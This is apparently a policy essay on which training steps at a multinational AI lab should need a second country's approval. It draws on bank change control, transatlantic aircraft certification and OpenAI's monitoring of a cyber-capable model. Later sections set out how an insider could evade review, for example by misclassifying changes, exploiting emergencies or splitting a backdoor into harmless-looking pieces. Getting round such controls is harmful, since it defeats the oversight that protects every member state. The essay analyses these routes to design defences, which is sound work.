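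Early evidence emerged on 7 August that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI then allowed work on Astra only in higher-security environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI's figures for reinforcement learning. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

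These percentages imply that Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the computing in question before the new restrictions, and that the total fell by only about 2%, which anyone watching the chips would hardly have noticed. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for computing they could no longer devote to the restricted work.

OpenAI's research was disrupted more than its use of chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff had also described slower testing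 while they upgraded security.

Steady chip use is weak evidence of steady progress because a lab will nearly always find work for expensive chips. The replacement work may be worth doing, but it was not the researchers' first choice, and sometimes it is not meant to improve a model. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the computing for Astra-class experiments went to tests of the new safety and security measures. A joint lab that judged its approval rule by chip use could therefore lose months of progress without seeing the loss in its figures.

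OpenAI's case is only partly comparable to cross-national approval, because most of the delay came from rebuilding systems, which a lab does once, while approvals would continue indefinitely. The closest parallel came after the initial shutdown, when OpenAI reviewed the paused jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

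The restrictions also fell hardest on one class of models, so researchers moved the chips to others. If every experiment needed a second country's approval, work on those other models would need it too. Researchers could keep the chips busy only by having approved experiments ready, and those would test ideas that were already a day or a week old.

OpenAI's new monitoring provides some control without making anyone wait for permission. Automated systems monitor the most capable models as they work and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use to produce their outputs.

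### A range for the loss

The table applies Greenblatt's rule to the worked cases. Every case assumes that each cycle needs approval, reviewers approve in the first round, and the lab hires enough extra reviewers for its researchers to keep doing research.

| Who is working | Cycle | Wait | Loss for work done in sequence | Loss in overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, reviewer nearby | 24 hours | 4 hours | 14% | 8% |
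| Researcher sped up by AI, reviewer nearby | 9.6 hours | 4 hours | 29% | 17% |
| Researcher, reviewer in a distant time zone | 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% | 32% |
| AI agent, reviewer nearby | 1 hour | 4 hours | 80% | 59% |

A joint lab that required approval for everything would probably lose between a tenth and three-fifths of its research speed. The loss would be near the lower end if people still run most of the experiments and the foreign reviewers work in the same building. If those reviewers are on another continent, a third is a fair guess. A lab that has handed most of its research to agents would be near the upper end and could lose even more, because an agent that waited 24 hours for approval of each one-hour cycle would lose 96% of its throughput. Parallel work would reduce all of these losses, but nobody has measured by how much.

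The estimate depends most on the length of the cycle. With a fixed four-hour wait, shortening the cycle from 24 hours to one raises the loss for sequential work from 14% to 80%. A lab has little control over cycle length, and would not want longer cycles anyway, but it does control the wait. Cutting the wait for an agent's approvals from four hours to half an hour would reduce the loss from 80% to 33%, but only with enough qualified reviewers from the right countries on duty day and night.

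## How do banks sort changes by risk, and does approval by committee help?

A joint lab could shorten the wait for approval by hiring more reviewers. It could also let most changes go ahead without waiting, as many banks do. A large bank may change its computer systems more than a hundred times a day. Most changes are routine, but a bad one can stop card payments, and an employee who could alter the payment software single-handedly could steal a great deal. Banks therefore sort changes by risk and keep the slowest form of approval for a minority of them.

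### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Banks usually sort changes into three classes. A standard change is one that staff make often and understand well, so the bank approves each type once, in advance. A normal change gets its own assessment before it takes effect. An emergency change goes in at once, or after a very quick approval, because waiting would do more harm. The bank does the full review later.

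An imaginary bank's website needs a new security certificate, the file that lets a customer's browser confirm that the site is genuine. Certificates expire on known dates, and the steps for replacing one are the same every time, so the bank approved a written procedure years ago. An engineer follows it, checks that the site still loads and records the change. If the engineer also wants to move the site to new servers that evening, the move needs its own assessment because the procedure doesn't cover it.

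Adding a bill-splitting feature to the bank's app is a normal change. The developer writes down what will change and how to undo it, a colleague reads the code, and testers try the feature. If the bank classes the change as major, the request goes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes to computer systems and is separate from the team making them. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Advisory on IT Change Management Best Practice in Financial and Insurance Institutions* suggests that the board consider, among other things, planned downtime and the other systems the change affects. Senior managers may also have to agree if the release falls in a freeze, a period when the bank avoids changes.

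The board can be slow. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes the classic board as meeting every two weeks, so a request that just misses one meeting could wait that long for the next. The Singapore association suggests more frequent meetings for banks with many requests. A bank can also assess some normal changes without a board, as InvGate's *Do We Still Need the Change Advisory Board?* points out.

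A bank needs an emergency change if, for example, card payments start failing at two in the morning. The engineer on call finds the faulty setting. Some banks convene an emergency board before the engineer corrects it. Luxoft's *What is a change advisory board (CAB)* describes this board as a few members of the full board who can meet at short notice. At other banks, the engineer corrects the setting immediately. In the morning, people who didn't make the correction review it and decide whether to keep it.

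### What the rules require

EU rules require banks to keep the people who approve changes independent of the people who request and make them. This requirement is in Article 17 of the rules that supplement the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on the computer systems of financial firms. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, lists these rules as in force. The requirement covers every change to software, hardware or security settings, however small. The official explanation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), is that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale". Banks must also plan how to reverse a change that goes wrong, and must document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them.

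Article 21 bars banks from giving anyone a combination of access rights that could be used to get around the controls. Without that rule, an engineer who couldn't approve a change might still be able to switch off the software that requires approval.

Article 17 doesn't require a committee. It doesn't mention approving a type of change in advance either, but a bank could presumably comply by having an independent team approve the type. Some smaller firms follow lighter rules, which Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* sets out. These firms must still record, test and approve changes, but the lighter rules have no clause about a separate approver.

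Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a review of technology changes in 2021. The review gives firms findings to consider but doesn't prescribe a method of approval. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned in *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* that managers could still face action under Britain's rules on personal accountability if failings continued.

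Regulators can also punish a bank for ignoring its own procedures. Swedbank paid a fine for not following its change process, then added more controls. Kosli, which sells compliance software to banks, calls the reasoning circular because the regulator never asked whether the process was a good way to manage risk. If a joint lab missed a required signature, member governments would probably treat it as a breach even if the change was harmless, which is a good reason not to promise signatures the lab can't deliver.

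### Sorting models by what depends on them

Banks also use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud and estimate losses. The main American guidance on checking these models, known as SR 11-7, dated from 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced it. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, although regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices.

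The guidance sorts models by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions rely on the model's output, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. A model generally counts as riskier if its purpose is to help the bank meet legal requirements or manage its financial risks.

For example, a bank might use one model to forecast how much paper its branches need and another to estimate losses on all its mortgages. The bank may only need to put the first model on a list and watch whether its use changes. The second needs thorough testing and independent review, generally before anyone uses it. If the bank urgently needs a model before the review is complete, it can limit what staff use the model for and monitor it more closely, much as it would with an emergency change.

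Regulators call the reviewers' job "effective challenge". It requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A foreign approver in a joint lab would also need all three, but being from another country would provide only some of the independence.

A joint lab couldn't adopt the guidance as written, because it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. Its way of sorting changes by risk is still useful. A small edit to an important model can matter more than a complete rewrite of a trivial one, so counting changed lines is a poor way to measure risk.

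### What the FCA found in a million changes

The FCA's review covered changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. In its summary, the FCA reports that failed technology changes caused a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harmed consumers and markets. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the full review, reports that only 1.6% of changes led to an incident, but that still made 13,767 incidents. The rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency ones, according to law firms' summaries.

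The summaries put the total at over a million changes, but their other figures give a lower total. If 13,767 incidents are 1.6% of the total, there were about 860,000 changes. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, and Pinsent Masons' figures imply about 24 firms, which makes 840,000. Perhaps the FCA left some changes out when it calculated the rates. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between types of change.

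The joint lab imagined earlier would make 5,000 changes each working day, or about 1.25 million a year, more than all the firms in the FCA's sample combined. A committee able to handle a bank's major changes could not keep up with every change at the lab.

Major changes caused about 2,600 incidents, which implies that there were roughly 68,000 major changes, or 8% of all changes. They were individually the riskiest but caused only about a fifth of the incidents. The rest came from changes that firms hadn't classed as major, which a board that reviewed only major changes would not have seen.

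The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board didn't reject a single change all year, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA questioned whether such boards work as a safeguard. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), it suggested that they may act more like "flight control". In that role, a board would keep changes from colliding without judging whether each one is sound. Johnston, in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (2021), goes further and calls the boards "risk theatre", but he was writing for Kosli, whose software is meant to replace them.

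The low rate for emergency changes is surprising, since they skip most of the usual checks. The FCA wasn't sure of the reason. Staff may take more care in an emergency, or they may not record a second incident if payments are already down and the first repair fails.

The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms that had kept the same arrangements for governing changes for more than a year, and at firms that released smaller changes more often. Heavy reliance on manual review was one of the practices it linked to failure. Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021) concludes from the review that firms should automate approval of smaller operational changes and make better use of their boards.

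### What the DevOps surveys found

More evidence on boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment, a research group at Google Cloud. DevOps is the practice of having the same teams, or closely linked ones, write software and run it. The group shares the acronym DORA with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, but from here on DORA means the research group.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people, 38% of whom worked in technology and 12% in financial services. The researchers advertised the survey through email lists and social media and asked people to pass it on (snowball sampling). They sorted respondents into four groups, from "elite" to "low" performers, by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly service recovered after a failure, and what share of changes failed, meaning that they made the service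 worse and needed fixing.

In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations sent significant changes to an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. Its data instead supported the idea that extra approvals slow teams down, leading them to release changes in large batches, which fail more often. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

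The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a board that only delayed releases would push teams towards the bottom group. The survey also relied on people's own reports about their organisations, and DORA acknowledges that it probably reached mostly organisations that already knew about DevOps. People in those organisations may dislike boards to begin with.

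Puppet and CircleCI, which both sell tools for automating software work, found in their *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) that firms with less rigid and less manual approval managed changes more effectively. A Forrester survey found that firms with effective change management had much better availability, meaning that their systems were running more of the time. It also found that many firms still sent every change to a board, whatever the risk. Together, the surveys suggest that organisations need some control over changes but often choose a clumsy one.

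DORA prefers to control changes through peer review. Many security standards, including the one for handling payment cards, require someone other than the author to approve a change. A colleague on the same team can do that while reviewing the code, as long as the software records who wrote the change and who approved it. The software can also enforce limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. ISACA's *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, written for auditors, likewise recommends settings in code-storage tools that enforce separation of duties.

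It is less clear whether a teammate is independent enough for the EU's rules. Article 17 requires the "functions" that approve changes to be separate from those that request and make them, and two programmers who review each other's changes belong to the same function in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Why boards may be better than they look

The FCA and DORA both found correlations, and the cause could run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, a survey would find boards at troubled organisations even if the boards helped. Company size could also explain the correlation, because companies with more than 5,000 employees did worse in DORA's survey and large companies are probably also the most likely to have boards. None of these studies compared changes randomly assigned to a board with the rest.

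A high approval rate is also weak evidence that a board is useless. Suppose staff plan 1,000 changes, 100 of which have a serious fault. They expect hard questions from the board, so they find and repair 80 of the faults before the meeting. The board then rejects ten of the 20 changes that are still faulty and approves everything else. Its approval rate is 99%, but 90 of the 100 faults never reach customers. Without the board, staff might have repaired far fewer. We can't tell from the FCA's figures whether a board works like this one or approves almost everything without reading it.

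The evidence that boards cause delay is stronger than the evidence that they fail to prevent accidents. Waiting for a meeting takes time, but on failures, DORA has only a survey that detected no benefit. Forsgren, Humble and Kim went too far when they called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which Johnston quotes.

### Catching accidents and stopping sabotage

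All of these figures are about accidents, while a joint lab would use full dual control mainly against a deliberate insider. Knowing who will read the code may deter a saboteur from trying, but it doesn't affect an honest programmer's mistakes.

A review that misses most bugs could therefore still deter sabotage. If reviewers have an independent 20% chance of catching each harmful change, an insider who needs to make five has a 67% chance of being caught at least once. A government that could lose its place in the joint lab might not take that risk.

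The calculation overstates how often reviewers would catch sabotage, though, because a saboteur can choose the moment and the reviewer, and can make a harmful change harder to spot than an accidental bug. Reviewers might catch only one sabotage attempt in 50, in which case the chance of being caught over five attempts is under 10%. Getting caught may also have few consequences if the change looks like an honest mistake. The reviewer asks for a correction, and the insider apologises and tries something else a month later. Deterrence works only if somebody keeps track of suspicious mistakes and investigates when the same person makes several.

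Statistics like the FCA's and DORA's would also miss successful sabotage. A hidden backdoor causes no outage and needs no repair, so both would count it as a successful change. We therefore can't use their figures to judge whether boards have stopped insiders.

There are still good reasons to doubt that a committee is the best defence against sabotage. DORA warns in its guidance on approving changes that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Committee members who read only a summary rely on its author, who may be the saboteur. An expert who reads the change itself is more likely to notice something wrong.

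An insider would also look for the route with the fewest checks. Someone who can label a change as standard can avoid review, and someone who can declare an emergency can act first and explain later. A saboteur might even cause the emergency. The low failure rate of banks' emergency changes doesn't show that the emergency route is safe from sabotage, because the staff who made those changes were presumably trying to fix things.

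### What a joint lab could borrow

Approving changes by type would work well for AI training too. Staff from two member states could examine a kind of routine change once, agree on its limits, and then let colleagues make such changes without asking. Aviation authorities also exempt minor changes from the full process. The lab's software would have to check that each change stays within the limits, since a change's author can't be trusted to classify it. Sorting would also help reviewers concentrate on the changes that need careful thought. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, partly because it leaves people too little time for those changes.

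Peer review could provide separation of duties without a committee. For changes that need a second country's approval, the reviewer would be a colleague from that country who works on the same part of the system. That person knows the code, can answer quickly, and is independent of the author's government even if the two work closely together. But they may become friends, and people check their friends' work less suspiciously. The lab could reduce this risk by rotating reviewers, though some would then know the code less well.

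Banks' experience also supports keeping changes small, but staff will do so only if approval is quick. The lab would also need to watch for an insider who splits a backdoor into pieces that each look harmless. A reviewer who sees only the latest change could miss the backdoor, so the software should also show what the same author recently changed in related code.

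## How do aviation authorities sort changes, at home and across borders?

Aviation authorities sort changes somewhat as banks do within a single company, but they have also had to agree with foreign authorities on which changes need a second country's approval. A European airline can't fly an American airliner until the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approved the design, even if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already has. Some later changes to the design also need both approvals. The arrangement between the two authorities is the closest working precedent for cross-national approval with risk tiers.

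### Three ways of sorting at home

The FAA and EASA both divide changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major. *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the rules under which they approve each other's aircraft, defines the two categories. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, the way the aircraft operates, or anything else that affects its fitness to fly. Every other change is major. Swapping a cabin reading light for a similar one of the same weight would normally be minor, while fitting a heavier engine would be major. In the EU, a change that may affect noise or emissions also counts as major, whereas the FAA judges those effects separately.

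A minor change may still need approval. ARSA (2020), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, points out that the EU system requires approved technical data for every change. The American system requires it only for major alterations, though a mechanic must always leave the part fit to fly.

Software is graded by the worst effect its failure could have. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as the program that moves the control surfaces of a fly-by-wire airliner. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures. Level E is for software whose failure wouldn't affect safety, such as the program that plays films on seat-back screens.

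The developer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Thirty of the objectives at Level A, 18 at B, five at C and two at D require independence, which generally means that someone other than the author does the checking. From Level A to Level C, the number of objectives falls by only an eighth, but the number requiring independence falls by five-sixths. The checker can work for the same company as the author, and usually does.

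Maintenance has a simpler rule. American airlines must list the tasks that could endanger an aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part, and a second person must inspect each one. For example, if a mechanic crosses the cables that raise and lower the nose while reconnecting them, the aircraft will dive when the pilot tries to climb. An inspector must therefore check that the controls move the right way before the aircraft flies. Only someone with authority over inspections can overrule the inspector, so the mechanic's boss can't do so to get the flight out on time. EU rules require a similar check after critical maintenance tasks.

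### Three routes across the Atlantic

When an American company sells a product in Europe, the FAA is the home authority and EASA is the foreign one. For a European product sold in the United States, they swap roles. Validation is the foreign authority's review of a certificate issued by the home authority, and the procedures are designed to keep that review as small as possible. A change can take one of three routes.

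Under acceptance, the home authority checks the change against both sides' rules, and its approval counts in both places. The foreign authority does nothing, so there is no application to it and no second certificate. All minor changes take this route. Many major changes do too, if the original manufacturer makes them, they raise none of the concerns on an agreed list, and they don't require a certificate to be reissued.

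Streamlined validation is for changes that raise none of those concerns but need a new or amended foreign certificate. For example, a company other than the aircraft's manufacturer might design a new cabin layout and get an FAA certificate for it. EASA then receives a description of the change, a copy of the certificate and the FAA's statement that the design meets EU rules. EASA checks that the package is complete and issues its own certificate without examining the engineering.

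Under technical validation, the foreign authority's engineers examine only the parts of the design that raised a concern. They list those parts in a work plan, which their managers must approve. They must also justify any request to read a test report. The home authority checks the rest of the design against the foreign rules on the foreign authority's behalf.

| Route | Typical case | What the foreign authority does | Time limit |
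|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A minor change, or a routine major one by the manufacturer | Nothing | None needed |
| Streamlined validation | A routine change that needs a foreign certificate | Checks the paperwork and issues a certificate | 15 working days, or 20 for a type certificate (the approval of a whole design) |
| Technical validation | A new airliner, or a change that raises a listed concern | Examines the parts that raised the concern | None |

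The current version of the procedures took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page. It combines the seventh revision, from November 2023, with an amendment. The amendment mainly changed the paperwork for exported parts. It also added a simplified approval for certain routine modifications to a single used light aircraft when that aircraft is imported into the EU. It did not change the time limits or the rules for choosing a route.

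### What triggers a full review

New aircraft designs always go to technical validation, but new piston engines and propellers usually don't. A major change to an existing design goes to technical validation if it meets any one of the ten triggers listed in the procedures.

Several triggers concern novelty. A change goes to technical validation if it uses new technology, if it uses familiar technology in a way that casts doubt on the thinking behind it, or if the applicant wants to prove safety by a new method. "New" means new to the foreign authority as a whole. If the authority has seen a technology before but the engineers on the project haven't, their managers are supposed to brief them. This rule prevents an inexperienced reviewer from reopening settled questions.

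Other triggers are a new exemption or special safety condition, a change the home authority classes as "significant", and a change that affects a safety order the foreign authority issued on its own. Certain effects on noise, emissions or crew training also count. The home authority can send any other change for technical validation if it thinks this is wise.

The remaining trigger is a published list of safety emphasis items, which are subjects the foreign authority wants to look at itself. EASA (2025) keeps a 20-page list for large American aeroplanes. It includes side sticks, lithium batteries, and touch screens that replace cockpit knobs and levers. Touch screens are on the list because they might distract pilots or register an accidental touch.

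A list like this covers disagreements between the two authorities as well as dangers, so some entries look trivial. One is the adapter plate that an airline fits between a seat and the cabin floor when the two don't match. EASA's policy on these plates differs from the FAA's, so EASA doesn't leave the question to the FAA.

The authorities can take a subject off the list by settling the disagreement. For instance, they interpret the same rule on testing flaps differently, but since June 2024 the subject hasn't triggered technical validation if the applicant follows a method they have agreed on. The procedures also provide for a second part of the list, for subjects on which the foreign authority still has its own requirements but trusts the home authority to apply them. These subjects don't trigger technical validation either.

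The official aim is to shrink the lists, but authorities add subjects as well as remove them. In December 2025, EASA removed two entries on off-the-shelf electronics and added one on multicore processors. EASA's *EU/US BASA Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List for CS-23* (2024), which covers small aeroplanes, has 20 entries, including automatic throttles and the methods developers use to prevent errors in complex systems. The FAA publishes its own list for European airliners.

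### Who chooses the route

The company that applies proposes a classification, and the home authority checks it. The foreign authority must then proceed with that classification, even if it disagrees. It can only mark the case for a later audit. Audit results can change the rules for future cases, but the foreign authority isn't supposed to use them to question a certificate already issued unless it finds something unsafe or a breach of the environmental rules.

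Not every country places this much trust in another government. *Aviation Certification* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the procedures the FAA has with five trading partners: the EU, Canada, China, Japan and Brazil. It reports that under three of these procedures, the foreign authority starts from the home authority's classification and can object through a set process. Under the other two, the foreign authority has to confirm that it agrees with the classification.

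Under the US–EU procedures, the two project managers try to settle other disagreements first, then their managers, and so on up to a joint board of senior officials from both authorities. If the disagreement is about what a rule means, the interpretation of the authority that wrote the rule prevails. The home authority can also escalate when the foreign authority puts something in its work plan that none of the triggers covers.

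### Fifteen days, or fifteen months

The limits of 15 and 20 working days were already in place when EASA explained them to American applicants in *FAQ n.44038* (2018). An applicant later asked whether the authorities would shorten the 15 days, since an aircraft might be grounded in the meantime. EASA answered in *FAQ n.104936* (2019) that 15 days was the maximum and that a technical review would need "adequate time".

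GAO found that four of the five procedures, all except Canada's, set limits of 15 to 45 working days for streamlined validation. None of the five set a limit for completing a technical validation, but the US–EU procedures do limit two early steps, giving the foreign authority ten working days to acknowledge an application and 30 to ask for anything missing.

GAO notes in its follow-up that in November 2024 the FAA set a target for 80% of the simpler validations to meet their time limits. The target suggests that many had been late. The FAA also wants half of the more complex validations to use a work plan within five years. Since 2025, the work plan templates it shares with Europe, Canada and Brazil have included time frames, so even technical validation now has some form of schedule.

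American companies submitted 3,975 applications for validation abroad from 2019 to 2021, 40% of them to EASA. The total works out to about five per working day for the whole American aviation industry, compared with 5,000 changes a day at the imaginary joint lab. The gap is partly due to aviation's smaller changes, such as a new reading light, never becoming applications. Leaving those out gives the authorities time to review new aircraft.

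Some technical validations cause long delays. In 2012, an American company applied to the FAA and a foreign authority at the same time for approval of a new airliner, hoping to receive both approvals together. The FAA issued its certificate in 2018, but the foreign authority took another 15 months, which lengthened the roughly six-year process by about a fifth. The company delivered aircraft late and had to pay its customers penalties. It blamed staff turnover at the foreign authority, too few people assigned to the project, and arguments over how to interpret rules that the two countries had supposedly already aligned.

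This account comes from the company, and GAO doesn't name the country. GAO's other evidence on delays comes mostly from interviews with 14 manufacturers and trade groups, which all have an interest in faster approvals, and GAO warns that their views may not be typical. EASA declined to take part. Still, officials from two foreign authorities admitted that they often had more applications than they could review at once, and a joint lab would face the same queueing problem.

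### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. According to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), the FAA had accepted Boeing's assessment that the MAX was a derivative of an older, already certified 737, so it amended the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one.

One difference from the older model was software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's involvement. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor set it off repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of the software as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The crews in the accidents faced several alarms at once and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

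The software also became more powerful during development. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing didn't send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA, and key FAA engineers said they hadn't known about it. A rating that was reasonable when made can thus be wrong six months later. In a joint lab, an experiment that starts in the logged tier could similarly grow until the main training run depends on it, so the lab would have to check the tier again when promoting the experiment.

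Validation by EASA and other foreign authorities didn't prevent the MAX accidents. Their reviews relied heavily on the FAA's work, and the FAA had delegated part of the checking to Boeing. If the first party to check misjudges a risk, the later ones may never examine it. This doesn't prove that the current rules would fail in the same way, because the authorities approved the MAX in 2017, before the three-route system took its present form in March 2018. But a foreign reviewer who examines only what the home side has flagged can still miss risks that the home side misjudged.

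After the accidents, foreign authorities trusted the FAA's certificates less and so requested more information, according to 12 of GAO's 14 interviewees. The requests were mostly about how pilots use the controls and what designers assume pilots will do in an emergency, subjects on which foreign authorities had generally relied on the FAA's judgment. FAA officials had also noticed more requests for data and testing. In September 2021, EASA expanded its trigger list to include systems that automatically stabilise an aircraft, and in April 2022 the FAA added human factors to its own list, though neither gave the accidents as the reason.

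Lost trust only partly explains slower approvals. American companies were already complaining to GAO about them in 2015. Thirteen of the 14 interviewees also blamed growing differences between rules, often because EASA updated its rules faster than the FAA did. Nine said that foreign authorities sometimes ignored the work plans or worked without them.

Eleven thought that some authorities asked for data partly to learn about new technology, and some worried that trade secrets could pass from an authority to the companies it regulates, especially in China. One engine maker believed the authority had no right to demand certain technical data, but handed it over because refusing would have delayed the aircraft. This problem would be worse for a joint lab, because anyone who approves a change has to see it, so each additional approver is another person who could leak it.

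The FAA and EASA are still trying to bring their systems closer together, though their agreement dates from 2008. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they announced that their leaders would regularly review how they approve new kinds of aircraft. AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026) lists closer alignment with the FAA among EASA's aims for helicopters. Given how long this has taken, member states of a joint lab shouldn't expect to settle their tiers in the first year.

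### What a joint lab could copy

The trigger list is probably aviation's most useful idea for a joint lab, because checking a change against a list of specific subjects takes minutes, while arguing about whether it is "risky" would take much longer. The list should include subjects on which the member states disagree, even if most engineers think them harmless. There should be a way to remove a subject once the states have agreed on how to handle it, and to add one quickly after an accident.

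Deadlines would suit the middle tiers. The lab would have to count them in hours, since many experiments last less than 15 working days. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the request should go to another reviewer from an eligible country. Approving it by default would be dangerous, because an insider could submit a harmful change when the reviewers were busiest and wait for the deadline to pass. For the most serious decisions, aviation's practice of setting no overall time limit seems right, although a published schedule would help people plan.

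The lab would also need a procedure for escalating disputes. If EASA and the FAA can't agree, each can still decide which aircraft may fly in its own territory. But a joint lab trains one model for everybody, so a dispute between Germany and Japan over a dataset must end in a single decision. Because the training run might be waiting for that decision, each level of escalation should have a time limit, which the US–EU procedures don't provide.

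Other parts of the system depend on conditions that a joint lab wouldn't have. Aircraft designs change slowly, and certifying a new airliner takes several years. Manufacturers generally have five years to complete it. A wait of fifteen working days is a little over 1% of five years, so hardly anyone would redesign the system to save a week. Many AI experiments are so short that the same wait would be a serious delay.

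The authorities also don't guard against sabotage by each other. Their procedures rest on "mutual confidence", and EASA worries that the FAA might overlook something, not that an FAA engineer might hide a fault in an aircraft on government orders, so the home authority can safely choose the route. In a joint lab, the same rule would let a saboteur's own colleagues decide that a change needed no foreign approval. Someone from another member state, or software that no single state controls, would have to set the tier.

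The published list helps an honest manufacturer prepare, but it would also show a saboteur which subjects nobody checks. Each aviation authority already audits a sample of the approvals it accepted without review, which is a partial remedy. The lab could do the same more often, choose the sample at random, and examine some of the changes before they take effect, so that no insider could be sure of avoiding a foreign reviewer by sticking to subjects that aren't on the list.

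## What makes a training step risky enough for two signatures?

Banks and aviation authorities classify changes mainly to guard against honest mistakes. A joint lab also has to guard against a colleague who means harm, so it needs its own way of deciding which training steps should require approval from two countries.

### Four tests

The lab can ask four questions about any step. How much of the final model can one change affect? If someone tampered with the step, would anyone find out later? Could the lab undo the damage? How often does the step occur? Frequency matters because requiring approval for a constant step would slow training far more than requiring it for a rare one.

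None of these tests is enough alone. Suppose an engineer deletes the last checkpoint of an abandoned experiment. Nobody can restore the checkpoint, nobody is likely to notice, and such deletions are rare enough that requiring a second signature would cause little delay. The deletion meets three of the tests, but it can't affect the final model, so a second signature would protect nothing.

A step's reach can also be a misleading guide to its risk. For example, raising the learning rate (how much each batch of data changes the model) halfway through the main run affects every weight. But if the new value is harmful, the model's errors will probably jump within hours, and the engineers can go back to the checkpoint before the change. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about crude damage to the weights. Developers record the model's error at each checkpoint, so a sudden drop in performance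 stands out.

### When a signature is worth its cost

A simple rule combines the four tests. Require full dual control when

q(m0 − m1)H > c

Here q is the chance that a given step is an attempt at tampering or theft. m0 is the chance that the attempt gets past the lab's ordinary checks, and m1 is the chance that it also gets past someone from a second country. H is the average harm, in dollars, from an attempt that gets through, and c is the cost of the approval, including delay. The left side is the harm that one signature prevents on average. Reach raises H, while later detection and the ability to undo a change lower it. Frequency affects both q and the total cost.

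Suppose, using invented numbers, that one step in 100,000 is an attempt, the second signature lowers its chance of getting through from 90% to 40%, and success does $10 billion of damage. The signature is then worth 0.00001 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50,000. If the change can do only $100,000 of damage, perhaps because it affects one small experiment, the signature is worth 50 cents. A 40-minute review at an assumed $150 an hour costs $100, which is far less than the signature is worth in the first case but 200 times what it is worth in the second.

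Delay can cost far more than the reviewer's time. A run on 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $20,000 an hour, so if the chips sit idle for four hours while the lab waits for a signature, the approval costs $80,000. That is too much even in the $10 billion case. The lab should ask for approval before the chips are free rather than skip it, because skipping it would leave the most dangerous steps unchecked.

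### Living with bad guesses

Nobody has good figures for q or H. There seems to be no public count of sabotage attempts by AI companies' own staff, and any count would miss the successful ones. H depends on what people later use the model for, which the lab may not know during training. Member governments will also disagree about q, because those that distrust their partners will assume a higher value.

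Insiders also respond to the rules and don't choose steps at random, so a step's q can change. The imaginary lab makes about 1.25 million changes a year. If one of them is an attempt, and every change is equally likely to be it, q is one in 1.25 million and a signature on a $10 billion step is worth $4,000. If the attempt is sure to be among the 250 changes a year that matter most, q is one in 250 and each signature on them is worth $20 million. Reviewing those 250 changes costs $25,000 at $100 each, while reviewing everything costs $125 million. It's also a mistake to guard one step heavily and leave a similar one open, because the insider will use the open one.

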